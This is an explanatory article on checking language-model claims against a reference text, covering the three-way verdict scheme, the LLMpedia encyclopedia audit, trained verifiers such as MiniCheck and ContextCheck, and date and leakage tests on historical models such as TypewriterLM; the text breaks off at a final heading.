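# Fact-checking a model's claims against supplied historical context, and how it fails

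## What checking a claim against a reference involves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text in which false statements look like true ones. A common safeguard is to compare each statement with a trusted text, such as an encyclopedia article, a news archive or a dated list of events. Researchers call this claim verification, or automated fact-checking. Journalists have long done this by hand, but in an automated system a second language model now usually makes the comparison.

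Some vocabulary first. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, whether it comes from a model's output or from a question that somebody puts to the model. The *reference* is the material that the checker receives as the basis for its verdict. The *verifier* is the component, usually a language model or a smaller trained classifier, that reads a claim and a reference and returns one of three verdicts:

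- **Supported:** the reference establishes the claim.
- **Refuted:** the reference contradicts the claim.
- **Not enough information:** the reference does neither.

A verifier is a function V(c, E) that takes a claim c and a reference E (for "evidence") and returns a verdict. Many systems also return the sentences of E that they based the verdict on, so a person can look them up.

### An example

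For example, a verifier might have only a three-sentence reference about the physicist Marie Curie: "She was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867. She received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died on 4 July 1934." All of this agrees with her encyclopedia entry. The verifier is then given four claims to check.

| Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | Supported |
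| Curie was born in 1865. | Refuted |
| Curie lectured in Prague in 1936. | Refuted, by inference from the date of her death |
| Curie lectured in Prague in 1908. | Not enough information |

The 1908 lecture is a made-up example. The reference contains nothing about Prague or 1908, and nothing in it rules the lecture out, which makes this kind of claim hard to catch. A reference that neither establishes nor contradicts a claim is a *silent reference*, even when it is about the right person.

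The verdict depends on the pair (c, E), not on the claim alone. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) builds this into its definition of the task. Changing the reference can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same. For example, Curie became a professor at the University of Paris in 1906, and her full encyclopedia entry supports that claim, but against the three sentences above the correct verdict is not enough information. A reference can also support a false claim. If a printer's error had changed 1867 to 1865 in the reference, the verdict on the false claim about her birth would be supported.

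Verifiers tend to confuse "refuted" with "not enough information", and designers sometimes define the difference in the instructions. In *LLMpedia*, a project in which a language model writes an encyclopedia, the prompt for the checking model allows "refuted" only where the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) explains that without such a rule, a naive judge treats a missing mention as a contradiction, which inflates the count of false claims.

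A reference can also settle only part of a sentence. In "Curie, who was born in Warsaw, lectured in Prague in 1908," the birthplace is established but the lecture is not. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a paper on fact-checking benchmarks, classifies a claim as "not enough evidence" when the evidence leaves some aspects of it open. The alternative is to split the sentence into *atomic claims*, each holding a single fact, and check them one at a time. Most full checking pipelines do this as an early step.

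### FEVER, the dataset behind the three verdicts

Researchers graded claims on a multi-point scale of truthfulness before FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, credit FEVER with introducing the three-way scheme "that has since become standard".

FEVER holds 185,445 claims, all written by people. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, turned them into short factual claims, and altered the claims by negating them, swapping one thing for another, or making them broader or narrower. For instance, an annotator could change "Barack Obama toured the UK" to "Barack Obama visited France". In a separate round, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from compared it with Wikipedia, chose a verdict and marked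 the sentences that justified it. About half the claims were judged supported, and the rest were split fairly evenly between refuted and not enough information.

The instructions to those annotators are still a good guide to what the verdicts mean. Annotators were to apply common sense but leave out their own knowledge of the world. Evidence can refute a claim by giving a different value for a *single-valued* relation, which allows only one value, such as a place of birth or Curie's year of birth. A date of death can also refute a claim, as with "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013", because he was dead by then. A list of someone's films doesn't refute a claim about a film it omits, since the list may be partial. An omission refutes a claim only in a *complete reference*, one known to list every fact of a certain kind.

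Thorne and colleagues wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled not enough information, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Many readers would call the claim refuted. The difference between this case and Armstrong's is subtle, and trained people did not always agree on the labels. On 7,506 claims, each labelled by five people, agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable for this kind of task, but it means that some disputes over a verifier's score are about where the border between labels lies.

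Some evaluations use more or fewer than three verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, add a fourth, conflicting evidence, for references that point both ways. Other evaluations use only two. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, note that some of these combine refuted and not enough information into a single "non-support" class. Curie's wrong year of birth, which the reference contradicts, would then get the same verdict as her true professorship of 1906, which the reference omits.

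### Whether it is true, whether the reference shows it, and how the verifier knew

People often confuse three questions about a checked claim: whether it is true, whether the reference establishes it, and whether the verifier used the reference to reach its verdict.

Journalists who check facts judge how true a claim is, and Truong and Tian counted 23 different ratings in a sample of 200 professionally checked claims. A verifier with a reference answers a narrower question, which is whether the reference supports the claim. FEVER avoids the labels "true" and "false" because its reference, Wikipedia, is only one source among many. The annotators who wrote its claims were told that some of the source text might be wrong and that they were not responsible for correcting it.

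*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for the narrower question. A statement s passes if a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source. In one example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although his age does not appear in the source. The test therefore allows simple inference, as in the case of Curie and the year 1936. The paper leaves the question of whether the source should be believed to other measures.

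It is harder to tell from outside how the verifier knew. A language model retains a great deal of information from its training. Researchers call this its *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some checkers use only this knowledge. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) describes verifiers that take a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and score its truth from the model's internal signals, without consulting a document. A verifier that is given a reference still has its parametric knowledge. When it returns "supported" for Curie's 1911 prize, it may have used the second sentence of the reference, or it may have seen the fact many times in training and would have given the same verdict if the reference were blank. Deng and colleagues point out that accuracy alone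 cannot distinguish these two cases.

Models that write answers with citations have the same problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a document that contains the answer. The model replies "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, which would produce the same output.

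To tell whether a model used the reference or its memory, someone has to change the reference. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the documents, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that reports the false date has used the documents, while one that repeats the original date has used its memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The models are small by present standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters. The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the original. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The figures therefore reflect the test as much as the models, but they do show that a model can cite a document it has been given and still answer from memory.

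An ordinary support check did not expose this. Abbas and colleagues ran a classifier that scores how strongly a passage supports a statement, and its scores were no better than chance at showing whether an answer came from memory or from the documents. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with what it has written from memory. That is plausible for unaltered documents, but the altered documents in their experiment no longer contained the remembered date, so the classifier must also have failed to detect a plain mismatch between two dates.

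Dedicated verifiers also return verdicts that the reference gives them no grounds for. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, their systems still decided 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't count all of these as errors, since a model can be right from memory. This does little harm for a famous fact like Curie's prize, but it matters when the fact is obscure or has changed since training, because the reader wrongly assumes the verdict is based on the reference.

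### Two ways to be wrong

A checker can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and which error is worse depends on the use. For scientific claims, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that wrongly affirming a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one, since endorsing a treatment that does not work can do more damage than holding back. An editor cutting a long biography might instead be more concerned about losing true details.

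A checker that has to answer yes or no can in principle avoid both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones when the reference settles the claim. It can't when the reference doesn't cover the claim. For example, Curie's 1906 professorship is real and her 1908 Prague lecture is made up, but the three-sentence reference mentions neither. Any rule that uses only the reference must therefore treat the two claims the same way. It either rejects both, including the real professorship, or accepts both, including the made-up lecture.

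When the reference doesn't address a claim and the verifier must still accept or reject it, the better choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true. Let p be that probability, A the harm from accepting a false claim and R the harm from rejecting a true one. Accepting does (1 − p)A harm on average and rejecting does pR, so accepting does less harm only when p is greater than A/(A + R). If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the verifier should accept only when p is above 0.8. But a reference that doesn't address the claim provides no evidence about p, so the verifier has to estimate it from how often similar claims turn out to be true or from its own parametric knowledge. Forcing an answer therefore encourages the verifier to rely on memory, and Abdaljalil and colleagues observe that evaluations with no option to decline push systems to guess.

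A checker can also *abstain* by returning a third verdict, "not enough information", instead of "supported" or "refuted". Abdaljalil and colleagues give no penalty for abstaining. Under that rule alone, a checker that never gave a decision would score best, so they report both coverage, which is the share of claims on which the system gives a decision, and the error rate among those decisions. A checker that abstains on both the professorship and the lecture makes no mistakes, but it doesn't help the editor decide which of the two to print.

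## An AI-written encyclopedia checked claim by claim

How often a checker has to abstain depends on how much its reference covers, and *LLMpedia* shows how large that effect can be. Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski, researchers in Dresden, released the project in March 2026 and have revised it since. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles entirely from parametric knowledge, then checked a sample claim by claim. The project is a useful worked example because it includes every step of a checking pipeline, and its prompts and verdicts are public.

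### Writing the articles and splitting them into claims

The encyclopedia started from one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. For each subject, a model proposed six or seven section headings, wrote an article under them, and added links to the people, places, organisations and works it named. The system dropped generic terms such as "engineer", merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", and queued the remaining names for articles of their own. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 articles. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about 120,000 each. None of the models could look anything up while writing.

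Checking every claim in a million articles would have cost too much, so Saeed and Razniewski audited 2,010 of GPT-5-mini's articles. They chose some at random and others by how many links separated them from Vannevar Bush. They used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, to extract up to ten atomic claims from each article, 20,092 in all. They instructed it to choose claims that state a single fact, name the subject instead of using a pronoun, and can be checked against an encyclopedia, and to skip opinions, vague statements and hedged language.

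This way of checking long texts began with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which people split model-written biographies into atomic facts and marked each one as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, and used the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with what they referred to.

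How a system splits a text into claims affects the text's score. Song and colleagues criticised an earlier pipeline, SAFE, for splitting one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Each claim counts separately, so trivial ones can raise an article's score. Some sentences lose their meaning when split, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones. A text can also combine supported facts into a false statement.

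Ten claims are only a small part of an article. In the portion that Saeed and Razniewski compared across models, GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words. Min and colleagues found about 35 facts in a typical 155-word ChatGPT biography, and at that density an 885-word article would hold around 200. The extraction prompt also does not specify a random selection. If the extractor favoured prominent facts, such as founding dates, the audit would make the articles look more reliable than they are.

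### Gathering evidence and counting verdicts

The system searched for evidence using only the subject's name. Saeed and Razniewski left out the article's own wording because searching with it would tend to find pages that agree with the article. Their two references were the subject's Wikipedia article and a set of up to three web pages, chosen with the help of a scored list of 133 sites that included other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They blocked Wikipedia and copies of it from the web search.

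Searching by name can miss facts about the subject that appear only on pages about something else. Min and colleagues found this problem in their own labels, where an annotator had marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on Arbore doesn't mention this, but its page on the newspaper lists him among the staff.

GPT-4.1 nano also acted as the judge. It read the evidence and a list of claims about the subject, then gave a verdict, a confidence score and a short explanation for each claim. For refuted claims, it also named the type of error, such as a wrong date or a wrong person. Suppose an article has N claims, of which s are supported, r refuted and u insufficient (the project's term for "not enough information"). *LLMpedia* reports s/N, r/N and u/N, and a "precision" of s/(s + r), which leaves out the insufficient claims. It calculates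 these for each article and averages them over the articles.

The main results come from a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia had no page on 433 of the subjects, and the last row of the table covers only those 433.

| Articles and reference | Articles with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
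| Random sample, web pages | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Subjects not on Wikipedia, web pages | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The audit rarely found contradictions. LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* page lists 17,224 supported, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable verdicts across both references. The total exceeds the number of claims because the system checked some claims twice.

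The share of insufficient verdicts depended heavily on the subject. For subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush, Wikipedia supported 94% of claims and was insufficient to judge 4%. For subjects six links away, it supported 56% and was insufficient to judge 43%, while the refuted share stayed at or below 2%. Saeed and Razniewski also had GPT-5-mini write articles on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia, and 13.3% of the verdicts on those claims were insufficient. The share was 19.1% for articles on the same subjects in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

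Changing the reference can have the same effect on a single article. In an example from *LLMpedia*, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual research conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and did not settle the other six. The web pages supported five of those six.

Wikipedia couldn't settle 30.5% of the claims, so the share that is true could be anywhere from 68.4%, if all the unsettled claims are false, to almost 99%, if all are true. Saeed and Razniewski at first treated the rise in unsettled claims as a problem of coverage. They wrote that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that the evaluation could not reach its knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish that. In September 2026 they more carefully described such claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". Most of the unsettled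 claims about the research conference held up, but one well-documented subject is little evidence about obscure ones.

The percentages may leave out the articles most likely to be wrong. Of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, 122 had no usable web evidence either, and their claims received no verdict. Some of these subjects may be real but obscure, and others may not exist. *LLMpedia* warns that a model can invent a subject and then write an article about it.

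### Why silence does not count as refutation

In *LLMpedia*'s verification prompt, a claim is "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. A claim is "supported" if the evidence states it or it follows directly from the evidence. All other claims are "insufficient", including those the evidence addresses only partly or not at all. The prompt words this rule as "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence."

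The prompt illustrates this with the claim that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim. Evidence that only describes the school's location and its art courses is insufficient, because the school could still have been founded in 1920.

A judge that marked claims as refuted when the reference simply didn't mention them would overcount falsehoods. It would also hide the distinction Saeed and Razniewski wanted to measure, between a model that makes things up and a reference that doesn't cover what the model wrote.

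A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of verdicts matters. Two articles each contain 100 claims. The reference supports 70 in each, but the remaining 30 differ between the articles.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 70 |
| Refuted | 2 | 28 |
| Insufficient | 28 | 2 |
| **Two-way result** | 70 supported, 30 unsupported | 70 supported, 30 unsupported |
| **Precision, s/(s + r)** | 97% | 71% |

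The articles get the same score with two verdicts, but using three shows that B has fourteen times as many claims that contradict the reference. Calling all 30 unsupported claims in A false would overstate its known errors by a factor of 15. Precision can instead understate A's errors, because it ignores the 28 claims that nobody could check.

A three-way scheme helps only if the judge applies it correctly. If the judge labeled half of A's 28 insufficient claims as refuted, the refuted count would rise from 2 to 16. GPT-4.1 nano sometimes made this mistake even with the rule in the prompt. Saeed and Razniewski therefore added a program that looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the explanation of a refuted verdict and changes the verdict to insufficient. It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

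A human check suggests that the program missed some. An annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the insufficient verdicts, 88% of the supported ones and 82% of the refuted ones. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because 82% agreement means the annotator confirmed 27 refutations, but the annotator's total for that verdict is given as 24. Both numbers are below 33, so the judge called claims refuted too often, and the true share of contradicted claims may be even lower than 1.2%. Measuring how well other verifiers recognise when a source doesn't address a claim would need tests designed for that purpose.

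The rule suits encyclopedia articles, which leave out most of what is true about their subjects, but it is too strict when an omission is evidence against a claim. Min and colleagues counted it as an error when a chatbot listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. Wikipedia's pages on Faye and the film don't mention each other, and Min and colleagues reasoned that they would if the role were real. Of 30 unsupported claims they examined from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, 7 were of this kind. *LLMpedia*'s prompt would label all 7 insufficient. It would also label insufficient a claim that someone won a Nobel Prize when the evidence is a complete list of winners without that person's name, even though such a list refutes the claim.

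Some researchers have preferred two verdicts because contradictions are rare. Song and colleagues started with three, but when people checked 320 claims against search results, only 9 were contradicted, so they merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class. This simplifies the verifier's task and loses little if the aim is to rank models by how much of their output is supported. However, the final scores can't show whether outright falsehoods are becoming more common.

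### What can do the judging

The verifier can be a general language model with a prompt, an entailment classifier, or a small model trained specifically to check claims.

An entailment classifier reads two short texts and returns a probability for each of the three verdicts: that the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These classifiers are trained mostly on single sentences and perform poorly on long documents. *SummaC* (2021), which checks summaries against their source documents, reports that they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. It therefore divides both texts into sentences or short blocks and scores each piece of the summary against each piece of the document. A document of 40 sentences and a summary of three would need 120 comparisons. The system then combines the scores into one, for example by averaging the best score for each summary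 sentence.

Comparing sentences in pairs makes it hard to combine information. The claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out follows from his date of birth and the album's release date. If those dates are in different sentences, neither sentence supports the claim by itself.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models to deal with this. A MiniCheck model reads a whole document and one sentence from the text under review, and returns a score. A score above 0.5 means "supported" and anything else means "unsupported". With several documents, the sentence counts as supported if any one of them supports it.

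Its training data came partly from GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. The researchers split a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences that establish it only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all the pairs. To create an unsupported example, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the document without one of those sentences. In the Harrison example, this would be like deleting the release date but keeping the date of birth. The model trained on this data had to learn to look for every piece of information a claim needs, because a document on the right topic could still lack one.

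MiniCheck's main advantage was its lower cost. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. The best MiniCheck model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at about a four-hundredth of the cost. It reached that accuracy by checking whole sentences, without first splitting them into atomic claims.

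MiniCheck can't distinguish a reference that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't address it. *MiniCheck* left out a separate verdict for contradictions because they were rare in its test data, and it trained the model to label both cases as unsupported. Bespoke Labs, which built a later and larger version, discusses the claim that Athens was the capital of Greece in 1828 in *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that*. Athens became the capital in 1834. MiniCheck would return the same verdict whether the reference gave that date, which refutes the claim, or only discussed Greek agriculture.

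A prompted general model reads whatever its instructions provide and can return as many kinds of verdict as the designer wants, along with reasons. Saeed and Razniewski added the rule about silence just by editing their prompt, whereas a trained verifier would usually need relabeled data and retraining. But each check costs more with a prompted model, and the model is less certain to follow its instructions, so Saeed and Razniewski needed a program to correct some of its verdicts.

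### Verifiers that read the context or explain the error

Checking sentences one at a time also makes pronouns hard to resolve. *LLMpedia* avoids this by having the extractor put the subject's name in every claim, but this rewriting adds a step and can introduce errors. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the sentences unchanged and trains a verifier to read the preceding sentences too.

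In their example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." According to the reference, the Stellar Pro has a titanium body and the Orbit Lite an aluminium one. The sentence is supported if "its" means the Stellar Pro and refuted if it means the Orbit Lite. ContextCheck reads the reference, the earlier sentences and the sentence being checked, then returns one of three labels, corresponding to supported, refuted and not enough information. One version writes out its reasoning first.

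Yin and colleagues trained ContextCheck, which has 8 billion parameters, on 96,000 examples. They tested it on sentences that depend on earlier ones, using macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives each verdict equal weight. On summaries of broadcast interviews, it scored 91.4, compared with 80.1 for the next-best specialised verifier. On 14 standard datasets of single sentences, the reasoning version averaged 73.5, compared with 72.8 for the strongest rival of similar size and 75.7 for GPT-4.1 with a prompt.

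There are two reasons to be cautious about the 11-point lead. First, a panel of four language models labelled the interview test, and three of them had also labelled ContextCheck's training examples for this kind of text. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with the panel, although Yin and colleagues also had people review some of the labels. On a dataset with human labels, ContextCheck led the next-best specialised verifier by about four points. Second, the sentences preceding each claim explain only part of the improvement. In a similar test on summaries of council meetings, most of the lead seems to come from the training data, since a version trained and tested without those sentences scored 88.6 instead of 92.2, and the next-best specialised verifier scored 79.7.

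*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what a verifier returns. A label alone doesn't tell an editor what to fix. For each sentence, their model returns the relevant passages from the reference, the type of any error, a justification and a corrected sentence. For the claim that Curie was born in 1865, a good answer would quote the reference sentence that gives her date of birth, identify the date as the error, and change 1865 to 1867.

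The model distinguishes six types of error: a wrong action or relation, a wrong person or thing, a wrong circumstance such as a time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, a wrong link between events, and information that the reference doesn't contain. Bai and colleagues created 15,660 training examples by having language models write accurate summaries and then insert errors of a chosen type. For example, a model created a wrong link by reversing the order of two events or swapping cause and effect.

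On 519 manually checked examples made with the same method, their better model averaged 92% accuracy across the error types and the error-free sentences. The best general model, GPT-4o with one worked example, reached 65%, and GPT-5 without an example reached 49%. General models did worst on wrong links between events, identifying at most 27% of them, compared with 89% for the trained model. That could be a serious weakness when the reference is a list of dated events. However, models got no credit for noticing a mistake if they chose the wrong error type.

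The advantage mostly disappeared on data that Bai and colleagues hadn't created. On FRANK, an older human-labelled dataset with the same error types, their model scored 77.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 with one worked example scored 77.1%. On six datasets that test only whether a claim is supported, their model averaged 83.7, behind GPT-5 at 85.9. Training on inserted errors seems to teach a model to recognise errors of that style, and a small model can then roughly match much larger ones on other data, but the clearer gain is in the explanations and corrections.

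Unlike *LLMpedia*, InFi-Check also counts a detail in a summary as an error if the reference doesn't mention it, even though the detail may be true. This makes sense for a summary, which should contain only what is in the document. If Saeed and Razniewski had applied the same standard to their encyclopedia, they would have counted nearly a third of the claims they checked against Wikipedia as errors, including true ones that Wikipedia leaves out.

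## A language model from 1913 checked against dated events

The judge in *LLMpedia* often couldn't settle a claim because its reference didn't address it. A list of dated events covers less than an encyclopedia, but it is better for checking dates because each entry gives one event and its year, so a claim with a different year contradicts the list. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to test a model whose training text stops just before the First World War.

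TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, came out in June 2026. It was trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them scanned books from Harvard Library's collections. Historians and social scientists want such models because an ordinary model's training data also covers what happened later. If someone asks an ordinary model to forecast the events of 1914 from the newspapers of 1913, it can draw on later accounts of those events instead.

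A correct answer about an event before the cutoff therefore shows that the model learned some history, while a correct answer about a later event shows *leakage*, meaning that text from after the cutoff got into the training data.

### The questions and the judge

Luo and colleagues took all 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and named the collection HISTORY-EVENT. Each event has a year and a short description, such as "The International Labour Organization is established". They asked each model whether it knew about each event and, if so, what happened and in what year.

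They first removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, because a model could copy the year from the question. Then they had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small modern model from Google, answer the other 2,148 questions. They kept the 1,744 questions where Gemini gave the same year as Wikipedia and showed that it knew the event.

Gemini also judged the answers of the historical models. For each one, it received four inputs:

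- the description of the event
- the year from Wikipedia
- its own earlier answer to the same question
- the answer under test

The first three make up the reference, and the fourth contains the claims to check. The judge needs the description because the model under test received it too. An answer that the International Labour Organization was "an organisation established for labour" would be true but would only repeat the question.

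The judge scored every answer by two criteria. The *strict* criterion requires the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the description, such as an outcome or a participant. The *relaxed* criterion doesn't require the year. Luo and colleagues treat the strict score as a lower bound on what a model can recall and the relaxed score as an upper bound.

### Right event, wrong year

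They gave the same questions to several other historical models. The largest was Talkie-1930, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900. The table gives results for events before each model's cutoff, using versions further trained to answer questions. TypewriterLM has two such versions, one tuned on about 1,000 examples and the other on about 288,000. The last column is the strict score divided by the relaxed score, which is roughly how often an answer with correct information also had the correct year.

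| Model | Events before cutoff | Strict | Relaxed | Strict as a share of relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 719 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 65% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 576 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 31% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller tuning set | 576 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 18% |
| GPT-1900 | 498 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 42% |

Checking dates separately from content is useful, as the two versions of TypewriterLM show. One version scores much higher than the other under the strict criterion, but their relaxed scores are almost identical. The two versions therefore recalled about as much about the events and differed in how often they gave the right year.

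*Introducing talkie* includes an example of such a mistake. Asked about the American president of 1936 and his main laws, a version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws. It dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, but Congress passed both in 1933. A checker that splits the answer into atomic claims can mark the laws as supported and the dates as refuted.

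HISTORY-EVENT's scores don't show whether an answer that passes the relaxed criterion but fails the strict one gave the wrong year or no year at all. For a fact-checker, a wrong year is a false claim, while a missing year is only an omission. The strict criterion also fails an answer that is one year off, just as it fails one that is a century off.

The criteria also overlap, because both prompts list the date as an example of information that goes beyond the description. An answer that gives only the correct year could therefore pass the relaxed criterion, and arguably the strict one, because the year could count as both the date and the new information. Asking about the year separately from everything else would have avoided this.

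The scores also depend on how a model was tuned, not just on what it learned about history. Talkie-1930 scored 2.9% on the strict criterion before tuning and 34.5% after. Some of that increase probably came from learning to answer a question at all. But the tuning used modern Claude models to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, so it may also have passed on some modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by limiting its practice answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

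The wording of the questions may also have lowered the historical models' scores. In a separate test of everyday reasoning, Luo and colleagues rewrote modern questions in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. They didn't rewrite HISTORY-EVENT this way, and an event may have a different name in a 1913 model's training text than on Wikipedia today.

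### Leaks from after the cutoff

For events after a model's cutoff, a good score is close to zero. The version of TypewriterLM with the larger tuning set passed the strict criterion on one of 1,168 such events (0.1%) and the relaxed criterion on about seven (0.6%). Talkie-1930 passed the relaxed criterion on about nine of 1,025 events (0.9%) and the strict criterion on none.

Luo and colleagues point out that the leakage test works only if a model can recall events from before its cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leakage by either criterion, but by the strict criterion it also failed every question about earlier events. TypewriterLM gave a strictly correct answer for only about one in sixteen events from the period it was trained on, so its training text could have described many later events without the test detecting it.

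A second measure doesn't rely on the model's ability to answer. Luo and colleagues gave each model a sentence with an event and its year, then calculated how surprising the text was to the model. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Before tuning, TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 on this measure for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model used for comparison, showed no such rise during the 20th century. This is good evidence that TypewriterLM saw little text about later events, but a few leaked documents would hardly change an average.

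Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers to likely sources. Neither answer was among those scored above, since one was a reply to a differently worded question and the other came from an earlier version of the model.

In the first case, TypewriterLM answered that "Czechoslovakia was proclaimed a republic on November 27, 1918." The likely source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. In the second case, the earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source is a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

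Both leaks have the same cause. The Harvard collection gives each item a main date. For an ordinary book, this is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it can be the year the series started. A volume that discusses events of 1918 could therefore carry the date 1882 and pass a filter meant to exclude everything after 1913. Levine and colleagues also list faulty catalogue dates as a cause of leakage, along with modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

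The Czechoslovak answer also shows that a judge that checks only the year can accept a wrong date. The model gave 27 November 1918. The likely source gives 18 October, when the country's leaders abroad issued a declaration of independence, and histories usually date the founding to 28 October.

### Gemini's three roles

Gemini chose the questions, wrote the reference answers and judged the results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the test towards events that Gemini, a modern model, can answer questions about. The filter removed 404 events, almost a fifth of those tried, because Gemini didn't give a satisfactory answer. If these were mostly obscure, the historical models would probably have done worse on the full list. The filter should also have removed some of Wikipedia's errors, because it kept an event only if Wikipedia and Gemini agreed on the year.

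Gemini's role as judge is more worrying. If its reference answer contained a mistake, Gemini would grade the historical model's answer against that mistake and might not detect it. Gemini could also fail an account that was standard in 1900 because it differs from the modern one.

Luo and colleagues don't report how often the judge was wrong, which matters most for the leakage figures because they are so small. If the judge wrongly passed one answer in 200, it would produce about six false leaks among TypewriterLM's 1,168 later events, nearly as many as the relaxed criterion found. So few answers were counted as leaks that a person could read all of them.

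Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured their judge's errors in *Chronologic*, which tests how well models can answer as someone from a given time and place between 1831 and 1930. For its simpler questions, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares a model's answer with one taken from a historical text, without being told which is which. They tested the judge on pairs of answers whose quality they already knew. It failed to reject 2.7% of the wrong answers and, by their estimate, would reject 4.2% of the correct ones. Those rates come from a different judge and a different task, so they don't carry over to HISTORY-EVENT. Still, an error rate of 2.7% would be acceptable when measuring Talkie's 34.5% but too large when measuring its 0.9%.

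### Every event on the list is real

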